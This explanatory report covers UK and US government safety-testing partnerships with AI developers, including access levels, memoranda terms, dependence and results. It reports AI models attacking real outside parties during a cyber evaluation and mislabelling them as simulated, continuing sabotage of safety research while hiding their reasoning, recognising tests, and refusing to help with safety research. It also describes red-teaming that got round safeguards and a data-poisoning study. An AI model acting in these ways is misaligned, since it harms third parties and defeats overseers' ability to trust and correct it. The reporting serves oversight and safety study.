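# Government partnerships with AI developers for safety research, and the risks of depending on them

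## What is a safety research partnership between a government and an AI developer?

A safety research partnership is a voluntary agreement under which an AI developer gives a government body access to its models, information about them, or staff time, for research on the risks of AI. The government provides testers and sometimes secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. Without such an agreement, it usually can't see the models before the public does. The United States announced its first two agreements in August 2024, with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI. The United Kingdom has also worked with both companies voluntarily.

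Most of this research concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A model may be a frontier model on release and no longer be one within the year. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was a frontier model, and the UK's minister for AI told Parliament that government scientists were testing it (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The same frontier model can write software, answer questions about biology and look for security holes, and this versatility sets it apart from conventional tools, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Testers therefore need to check more than one use.

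Developers keep many frontier models closed, running them on their own computers and letting customers send requests over the internet. Other models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds. A government researcher can study an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but only after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it. The Commons committee notes that Chinese developers in particular are releasing such models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards. To study a closed model, or any model before its release, the researcher has to ask the developer for access.

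Governments want to test AI models before their public release, which is called pre-deployment testing. The developer gives the testers access to a new model, and the testers set it tasks in areas such as hacking and tell the developer what they found. Developers frequently supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They do this because a publicly available model refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester who meets only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. By the date of the notice, CAISI, the American testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The company still decides whether to release the model, and the Commons committee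 points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the government and the company disagree about a model's safety.

Governments want each new model as it arrives because AI capabilities are growing so fast that test results soon go out of date. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, gave Parliament a measure of this growth from British testers, who track how long a cyber task a frontier model can be relied on to finish. Since late 2024 that length had doubled every five months, and the latest models were doing much better than the trend predicted. Doubling every five months is roughly a fivefold increase in a year.

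Governments and AI developers often set out their partnership in a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a signed statement of shared intentions that is usually not legally binding. The first American agreements were MoUs. Each set out a framework for the government to receive the company's major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. If one side stops keeping to an MoU, the other can complain or stop cooperating too, but it usually can't enforce the agreement in court.

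### AISI and CAISSI

On the government side stand two small public bodies, one British and one American, and both have changed their names along with their missions.

The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Rishi Sunak's government set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the AI summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the Labour government replaced "Safety" with "Security" and narrowed the institute's mission to grave dangers such as cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons, excluding bias and freedom of speech. It now has more than 100 technical specialists, by Narayan's count. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment testing and with drawing technical talent into government on salaries below those of the private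 sector. AISI tests and advises but does not regulate. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, reported in October that this position has become more delicate as calls for regulation grow.

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up inside NIST after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre became industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI, and national security and international competition are among its main concerns.

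The centre got its third name because the president renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in an order at the end of September 2026. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports the order together with a voluntary framework for self-regulation that technology executives signed. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) treats the new label as part of an effort to repair the technology's reputation. By 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

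CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. At the time, CAISSI had no permanent director. One director had lasted days and the next a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

Neither body began with a legal power to demand models from companies. In mid-November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that Britain's AISI still could not compel companies to share models and relied on their goodwill. A day later, the Commons committee listed the lack of statutory powers for access among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety.

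It may not hold for much longer. In October the government tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the move, reads the clause as giving broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make developers run tests themselves, and sanction those who refuse. On this reading, a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model. Ministers had described their plans more modestly. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, they undertook to explore stronger protection for hospitals, utilities and other essential services against AI-related risks, including autonomous systems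 that evade human oversight. Even on Smith's broad reading, the power would differ from a standing right for AISI to see every frontier model before release.

In the United States testing also remained voluntary. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding. A minister could then no longer abolish the office by decree, but the office would not necessarily have power over companies. In September the president asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". As of early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

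### One company in three roles

A government can test an AI company's models, do research with the company and buy services from it at the same time. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has had all three kinds of relationship with governments.

In a safety research partnership, an AI developer explains how its defences work and gets help repairing them, rather than only handing over a model and waiting for test results. An August 2024 memorandum of understanding (MoU) gave the US AI Safety Institute access to a developer's major new models for testing. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a closer relationship, a continuing voluntary collaboration in which Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the British institute tools and details of safeguards that are not public. The institute's specialists in adversarial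 machine learning, the study of how to make AI systems fail on purpose, used them to look for ways around the safeguards. The companies could then fix the weaknesses the specialists found.

Anthropic was also a government contractor. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced an agreement with the company, worth up to $200 million, to develop AI for national security. The relationship broke down the following year in a dispute over how the military could use the models.

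Each role gives the government a different interest. A tester should want to find problems and publish the important ones. A research partner wants to keep its access in future years. A customer wants a reliable service at a good price, and doesn't want to learn that a product it has just installed is unsafe. Different offices usually play these roles (the Commerce Department tested Anthropic's models, while the Pentagon bought from the company). This separation gives some protection against conflicts of interest, but less when the same ministers or White House oversee all the offices.

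The overlap can arise without bad faith because few companies build frontier models. A government that wants both to test the most capable systems and to use them will end up dealing with the same firms. Microsoft, which had sold software to the government for decades, signed an agreement with CAISI in May 2026, alongside Google DeepMind and xAI.

British policy in October 2026 also combined testing frontier AI with using it. Announcing the tests of Gemini 4 Argon, Narayan told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology. In the same statement, he announced an urgent expansion of the government's use of frontier AI in its own cyber defences. Two pilot programmes had used it to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. This work improves security, and a government can consistently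 want both independent testing and wider use. But the better such programmes work, the more the government depends on products that its own testers are supposed to judge impartially.

### Access dependence, supplier dependence and capture

People who worry about these partnerships often use the word "dependence" for several problems that need different remedies.

Access dependence is a tester's reliance on a developer's consent to study its models. Testers of most products depend less on the maker. The US highway safety agency can buy a car from a dealer, crash it into a wall and publish the results, but unreleased AI models are not for sale. Even a developer's consent is not always enough. In autumn 2026 AISI lost early access to new American models for 17 days after the White House asked the developers to hold them back.

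Suppose the town's school buys all its lunches from the same baker and has closed its own kitchen. The school now has supplier dependence, which means it relies on a vendor it cannot replace quickly or cheaply. Its switching cost is the money, time and service it would lose by changing vendors. The school would have to build a new kitchen, hire new cooks and serve sandwiches for some weeks in the meantime. A government department that has built its procedures and trained its staff around one company's AI model faces the same kind of switching cost.

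Regulatory capture is the bending of a public body's decisions towards the interests of the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribery. For example, a food inspector who has known a baker for years and hopes to work for the firm may start to describe mouse droppings as a minor matter. AISI and CAISSI are not regulators, but their findings can inform those who make the rules, so the danger applies to them too. ABC News reported that CAISSI's officials now report informally to the White House, and that some critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings in deference to the technology industry, while others expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Calling the arrangement capture would require evidence that the findings had changed.

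A law requiring the bakery to admit the inspector would end the inspector's dependence on the baker for access, but the school would still depend on the bakery for bread. A second bakery would give the school another supplier, but without such a law the inspector would need consent from both bakers. Even with every legal power and a choice of bakeries, an inspector might still be lenient with a baker who is a friend.

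### Three arrangements to compare

Governments have broadly three ways of organising their dealings with the developers, and many mix them.

- A government can rely on one supplier, building its services around a single company's models and perhaps doing much of its safety research with the same company. This is simple to run, and the two sides come to know each other's systems well. It also puts the most weight on one relationship.

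- It can practise multi-vendor procurement, which means buying from several suppliers so that one can stand in for another. Two contracts do not achieve this on their own, since the department must also be able to move its work across. Vendors may share a weakness, too. Smith observes that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models, so a British department with three American vendors could still lose all three to one decision in Washington.

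- It can pay for research itself, in universities, public laboratories or its own institutes, with staff and computers that answer to no developer. AISI's Inspect, a free and open-source toolkit for testing models, came from public money, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. No company can withdraw a tool like that. Yet public money buys independence only as far as the object of study allows. AISI pays its own scientists, and they still need a developer's consent to examine a closed model before release. Research free of that need has to work with open-weight models, with models that the state has trained for itself, or on questions that require no frontier model at all.

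## Why do governments do safety research with the developers themselves?

AISI has its own scientists and testing software, but no frontier model of its own. The developers have the models, including versions they never sell, along with documents explaining how the defences work, engineers who know the system, and the ability to fix the problems testers find. A government could answer some questions quite well without these resources, but it would learn the answers to others months late or not at all.

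### What only a developer can supply

A developer can show the government a model while there is still time to change it. A later review can still uncover problems, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, but it comes too late for the company to alter the safeguards before launch. Early access also lets officials warn others. UK AISI published its April 2026 results, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, with advice to organisations on security updates, access controls and logging.

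Only the developer of a closed model can supply versions with reduced safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the British and American testers versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, which let them start with the least protected version and work up.

Developers can give testers internal documents that help them decide where to look and how to judge what they find. Anthropic gave testers descriptions of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities, and detailed content policies with the criteria for judging an answer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company shared its internal guidance on biological misuse. Without such guidance, a tester who gets an alarming answer can't be sure whether the defence failed or the company meant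 to allow the question.

Time with the developers' engineers also matters. Between May and August 2025, the AISI and OpenAI teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI used what came out of each round of tests to build special configurations for the next. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open during critical phases.

Finally, only the developer can fix a closed model. If a government laboratory finds a serious flaw in one, publishing it helps attackers and keeping quiet does nothing to fix it, so the laboratory needs to tell the developer even if it found the flaw on its own. The AI Security Institute says it works with companies to inform governments about the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems, and it could not do the second alone.

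### What a tester learns at each level of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about it, and time. It grades access to the model from none before release up to full access to its internals. A tester might use such access to find out whether a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

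A government tester with only public access to a model can't start testing until the model is released. If the model then refuses to answer a question, the tester can't tell whether it knows the answer. Limits on the number of requests may also leave too few answers for reliable statistics.

With **black-box access**, the tester can put questions to the model before release and read the outputs, but can't look inside. In a generous version, the developer supplies a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, and switches off the classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers. The model then answers questions that would otherwise be refused or blocked. If an answer is poor, the tester can read the chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they reply, for signs that the model held back. But no one can try every question, and a more skilful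 tester might have drawn out a better answer.

With **grey-box access**, the developer opens up some of the model's internals. These can include log-probabilities, from which a tester can calculate how likely the model was to produce a particular piece of text. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905), while someone misusing the model who asks 10,000 times almost certainly will. Log-probabilities let the tester estimate the risk of a known dangerous answer without asking thousands of times. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on the tester's own data. If a small amount of extra training brings out a dangerous skill, the model's earlier poor answers wrongly suggested that it was safe.

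**White-box access** lets the tester read and change the activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, and fine-tune the model in any way. The tester can then search for internal patterns associated with dishonesty, for example. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods exposed capabilities that questioning had missed entirely.

A developer's documents and staff provide information that even white-box access lacks. For example, if a tester learns that the developer removed most virology from the training data, a poor answer about virology is stronger evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this "outside-the-box" access and includes source code, logs, organisational records and helpful-only models in it. Charnock and colleagues count helpful-only models as black-box access instead. Because definitions differ,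 a company's statement that it gave testers "black-box access" means little unless it lists what it gave them.

Time limits what testers can do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, testers can run the tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

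By these standards, the partnerships of 2025 gave testers fairly deep access, but not the deepest possible. OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic gave testers the live scores from its classifiers, which Charnock and colleagues would class as grey-box access. Neither company mentioned giving testers a model's activations or parameters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny. It also reports a gap between the secure testing arrangements that are possible and those that exist.

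Developers have reasons to limit outsiders' access. An evaluator who can see a model's log-probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design, and one who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can handle most of these problems with methods common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, audit trails and on-site reading rooms.

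Deep access also creates a danger, because the tester is running a powerful system without its usual restraints. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that on 28 July 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. The institute had given the models open internet access and disabled some safety filters. The models took 19 actions against outside parties, including an attempt to put malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). UK AISI (2026) later found that one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had wrongly described the real people it was targeting as simulated parts of the test. Anthropic responded that the field needed a broader conversation about how to evaluate increasingly capable agents safely.

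### What the developer gets in return

Since a developer can refuse, the partnership has to be worth something to it as well.

The most obvious benefit is expert testing at public expense. AISI's staff combine skill in attacking AI systems with knowledge of biology, while CAISI's staff combine it with knowledge of conventional computer security. Few companies could hire many such people, and a company's own engineers tend to share blind spots about a system they built. OpenAI said outside experts help it spot problems it might otherwise miss.

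Governments also know things that a company can't look up. Stopping a model from helping with nuclear weapons requires deciding which questions are dangerous, and much of the knowledge needed for that is classified. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes how Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, on a classifier to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic has used the classifier on real Claude traffic and says early data suggest it works well. CAISI's agreements also support testing in classified environments, and NIST says evaluators from across government may take part, with a task force of national security specialists giving regular feedback.

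Working with governments can also give developers credibility. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a reputation for safety probably helps companies attract talented staff and customers, and safety work may spare them the damage of a large accident. Anthropic names AISI and CAISI among its outside evaluators in its *Voluntary commitments*. A government's tests help a company's reputation more than the company's own tests do, but only while people believe that the government would report a bad result. A far-sighted company therefore has some reason to tolerate unwelcome findings.

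Partnership also gives developers a chance to influence the officials who write standards. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI's duties include helping industry develop voluntary standards and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. OpenAI argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI, as part of a single national regime. A company that operates across fifty states would prefer one set of rules, and it would already know the federal testers. Such influence can become regulatory capture, but a testing standard would probably be bad if nobody who had run a frontier model helped write it.

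The last reason is future sales, though the evidence is more circumstantial. OpenAI listed "increasing adoption of AI" among the results of its work with the two institutes. In a 2025 document for foreign governments, it offered support to countries that would prefer to build on American-made "democratic AI rails". NIST announced that CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. A company that wants federal customers therefore has a commercial reason to understand how CAISI tests. None of this shows that a developer has joined a safety partnership to win a contract.

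Companies may also take part because their staff believe the risks are real. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* left such values out of its analysis because it was unclear how they would affect research priorities, and because companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes rise. Commercial reasons are enough to explain why companies cooperate, but they are less reassuring about what a company would do if a test threatened an important launch.

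### What the work has produced

The best-described repairs date from 2025. In July, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but after further work its demonstration attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

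AISI spent that summer testing a different OpenAI system, the defences meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons. Its testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained classifiers.

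Both institutes tested successive versions of Anthropic's equivalent defence, before and after the company deployed it with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found various ways around it. Anthropic patched some individually, but in one case it concluded that a patch would not be enough and restructured the whole safeguard to address the underlying class of weakness. This is probably the largest single change that either company has attributed to government testers.

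The British government's total is larger but less precise. In March 2026, an MP asked whether the government had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In his written answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan mentioned none for AISI's research, but said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each addressed "dozens" of vulnerabilities before releasing their models. He also cited Anthropic's work on an assistant for the GOV.UK website and OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice as examples of the partnerships delivering for the country.

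Some of the joint research concerns AI in general, so any developer can use the findings. UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the text a model will learn from. Their results, which UK AISI published in October 2025, suggest that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed.

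#### Testing Claude Mythos Preview for hacking

The evaluations of 2026 show more clearly what testers do with early access. AISI obtained Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, when Anthropic was withholding it from general release because of its hacking abilities. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that the institute had been running cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare the new model with older ones like for like.

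AISI first tested Mythos Preview on "capture-the-flag" challenges, which require breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model had completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real attack requires many in sequence. AISI had therefore built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, from reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. By May, a newer version had completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the first in 6 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly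 in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

AISI cautioned that its simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that the model could take over small, weakly protected systems once somebody had given it access, but not that it could break into a well-guarded bank. However, performance was still improving when the model reached the institute's computing limit, which suggests that an attacker who could afford more computing would have achieved more with it.

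#### Testing whether models would sabotage safety research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to help with safety research. A model that secretly sabotaged this work could make later models more dangerous. UK AISI tested for this in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, using early versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 along with two older Claude models.

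The testers wrote 297 scenarios in which the model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company. In the first set of tests, they simply gave each model the work and found no sabotage by any of the four. In the second, they gave each model a task that an earlier AI had apparently begun to sabotage, and watched whether it would correct the problem or continue the sabotage. Opus 4.7 never actively continued it, but Opus 4.6 did in 3% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Mythos Preview in 7%. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it often reasoned about it privately while presenting its work as harmless. Its reasoning and visible output did not match in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

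The second set of tests is artificial, since a model may rarely inherit a half-finished act of sabotage. The first result is reassuring but may not carry over to real use, because all the models could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that in an earlier round, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. AISI later found that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused. It is unknown whether AISI's earlier findings prompted the improvement.

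### How much of this can an outsider check?

The evidence for the repairs comes almost entirely from people with an interest in the partnerships. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the detailed accounts and published them on the same day. AISI and NIST referred their readers to the companies' posts for details. Even AISI's judgement that OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger reached the public through OpenAI. Nobody has published a list of Narayan's "dozens", a measure of how serious the problems were, or a count of the problems that testers found but the companies didn't fix.

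The accounts are still worth taking seriously, because a company gains little by inventing an attack that worked half the time on its own product, or a weakness so basic that it had to rebuild its defences. The testers very likely found real faults, and the companies very likely fixed many of them. It is harder to say how much safer the products became. AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI, published in December 2025, offers some independent evidence of improvement. Its testers were taking longer to find a general way around a model's safety rules, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, though they could still get past every system they tried.

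AISI's capability and behaviour tests are stronger evidence, because the institute published their design, results and limitations under its own name. It has also published findings that must have been unwelcome to its partners. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and in October it published its investigation of Mythos 5.

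Less is public about the American work. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a technical report that the two institutes published in December 2024 on their joint tests of o1. The model assessments in the American centre's public list for 2026 cover Chinese systems from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. There may be good reasons to keep results about American models secret, especially where the testing was classified. But without those results, the figure of more than 40 completed evaluations measures only the amount of testing, and outsiders can't tell what the testers found or whether any company changed its plans.

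Failed cooperation is even harder to see. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) states that no mechanism requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to provide a model before release. The published successes may therefore make the system seem to work better than it usually does.

#### What would testers have found anyway?

Privileged access mattered more in some cases than in others. CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent helped it understand how the product worked, but the team attacked the released version. A skilled outsider might have found the same flaws, though perhaps later and perhaps without telling OpenAI. Anthropic says that its public bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, bring in many varied findings, but that specialist teams are better at finding subtle weaknesses.

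OpenAI conceded that AISI, when testing the biological safeguards, had tools and information that real attackers would lack, and that some of the failures would have been much harder for such attackers to find. This access let AISI find weaknesses quickly, before somebody else did, but it also means that some of the repaired weaknesses posed less danger than a simple count would suggest. AISI was also one of several testers. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns, so some of the improvement would probably have happened without AISI.

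The case for privileged access is strongest with Mythos Preview. The public couldn't use the model, so testers needed Anthropic's consent. Without it, they could have fallen back on open-weight models, but UK AISI estimated that the best of these trailed the closed frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that open-weight model about 8 months behind across a wider set of abilities. A government that relied on open-weight models alone would have learned what Mythos Preview could do perhaps half a year late, at about the time when anyone could download a model with similar skills.

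A government can measure much of a model's ability without a partnership once the developer releases it to the public. Moonshot AI, which has no announced agreement with CAISI, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking skills before 27 July, the company's deadline for releasing the parameters, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The delay can therefore be a matter of days, but the testers lose the chance to have the developer change something before release.

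Even the best early access misses problems that take time to appear. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports that the model's most worrying behaviour emerged only after a 24-hour review, when Anthropic's own staff were using it under monitoring. The paper concludes that tests before release remain necessary but that control should depend more on gradual deployment and continuous monitoring. To follow this advice, a government would need an early copy of the model and also records of how it behaves when used inside the company, which belong to the developer. Anthropic has agreed to open some such records to METR, a private evaluator investigating separate incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the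 incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks.

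## What do the agreements commit each side to?

Governments and developers usually make much looser agreements than the one between METR and Anthropic. Britain publishes its general memoranda with AI companies, which contain many plans to "explore" something and few promises. The United States has announced its testing agreements without releasing the texts, so outsiders have to piece the terms together from press notices and company blogs.

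### The British memoranda

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, signs the general memoranda. Narayan (2026), in *Government Departments*, told Parliament that by March 2026 DSIT had signed them with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Cohere and Anthropic. Safety research is only one of the subjects the memoranda cover, and two of them omit it.

In February 2025, Anthropic signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which is about a page long. Its main project is an AI tool to help citizens find government information and services online. Under its only clause on safety research, DSIT and Anthropic will continue the company's collaboration with AISI to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and will work together to reduce those risks. The rest concerns growth and infrastructure: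 scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI, support for start-ups and universities, and the use of Anthropic's data on how people use its models.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, is broader and more tentative. It first covers the use of AI in government and business, including justice, defence and education, and then infrastructure, where OpenAI might take part in AI Growth Zones, the areas the government has chosen for new data centres. Safety comes last, under "technical information exchange". The two sides will collaborate to understand and reduce risks, but everything more specific follows the words "may include": a new programme for sharing technical information, research with AISI, and work on safeguards. The company could therefore keep to the text without ever starting the information-sharing programme.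 OpenAI (2025) described the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025) is the most detailed of the three. It covers a possible "Gemini for Government" service, a version of Gemini that follows England's national curriculum, automated laboratories, and priority access for British scientists to the company's research tools. Its security section also goes further than those of the other two. Google DeepMind will exchange technical information with AISI about what frontier models can do and how they affect the world, including signs that AI progress is accelerating. It will also give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models".

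Google DeepMind promised AISI priority access, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did in its general memorandum. But the Google DeepMind text doesn't define "priority" or specify a number of days before release, a list of models, or a level of access. The company could therefore keep this promise either by letting testers put questions to a model or by giving them access to the model's internals. The two sides also left some of the scientists' access to be decided later. According to the UK government's *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, a press release from the day of the announcement, they would "now work together to determine priority access".

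Other memoranda have less to do with safety research. The Canadian developer Cohere signed one in June 2025, and DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions research with AISI as a possibility, alongside public services, training and defence. NVIDIA, the American chip designer, signed two that month. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI skills* (2025) is about training workers and students, and DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI and Advanced Connectivity* (2025) is about telecoms research. Counting all of Britain's AI memoranda therefore overstates the number of safety partnerships.

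A short memorandum can still be specific. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, signed one in June 2026. In the security section of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), the company and AISI agree to continue controlled studies of whether people can detect AI-generated voices, and a reader could check in a year whether they had done so.

#### The clauses on law and procurement

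The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda end with the same two sentences. Under the first, the memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", so signing it leaves any existing contract unchanged. Under the second, it "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", which seems to mean that the government has neither promised to buy anything nor ruled it out. Cohere and ElevenLabs agreed to almost the same wording.

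DSIT's memorandum with Google DeepMind has a fuller version, which says that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competition for contracts. Neither side has to pursue a commercial agreement, and there are no financial commitments. The two sides also say they don't intend to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest in a later procurement. Such a conflict would arise if, for example, Google's engineers helped a department write the requirements for a contract and Google then bid for it. This is plausible, because under the same memorandum the company may offer engineering help to government departments. But the clause only states an intention, so a rival bidder who felt cheated would have to rely on procurement law.

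#### The separate research agreements

AISI also has its own research agreements, including a research-only memorandum with Google DeepMind in addition to the general one. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared access to data and ideas, joint publications, and dedicated work between the two teams. The teams chose to start by studying ways to monitor a model's chain of thought and AI's effects on the economy. The announcement summarises the memorandum but doesn't include its text.

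ElevenLabs has a research memorandum too, which runs for three years and gives the government access to its voice models. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working with AISI when they signed their general memoranda, which mention that work only briefly. The details that matter most to a tester, such as how early it receives a model and whether the company sees the results before publication, may therefore be in unpublished documents. AISI may have firmer commitments than the vague public texts suggest.

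### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute announced its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. NIST said the agreements covered access to major new models and joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute also planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The announcement mentions no duty to act on the feedback. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the agreements still went further than the voluntary commitments 16 companies had already made to the Biden administration, because the agreements allowed the government to review models.

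The Trump administration kept both agreements but renegotiated them. In May 2026 a spokesperson said that they were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST said the new versions reflected instructions from the commerce secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy for AI. It didn't identify the terms that had changed, and it isn't public whether the companies now owe the government more or less than before. NIST's public descriptions of the agreements also changed, from "safe and trustworthy AI innovation" in 2024 to national security and "the state of international AI competition" in 2026.

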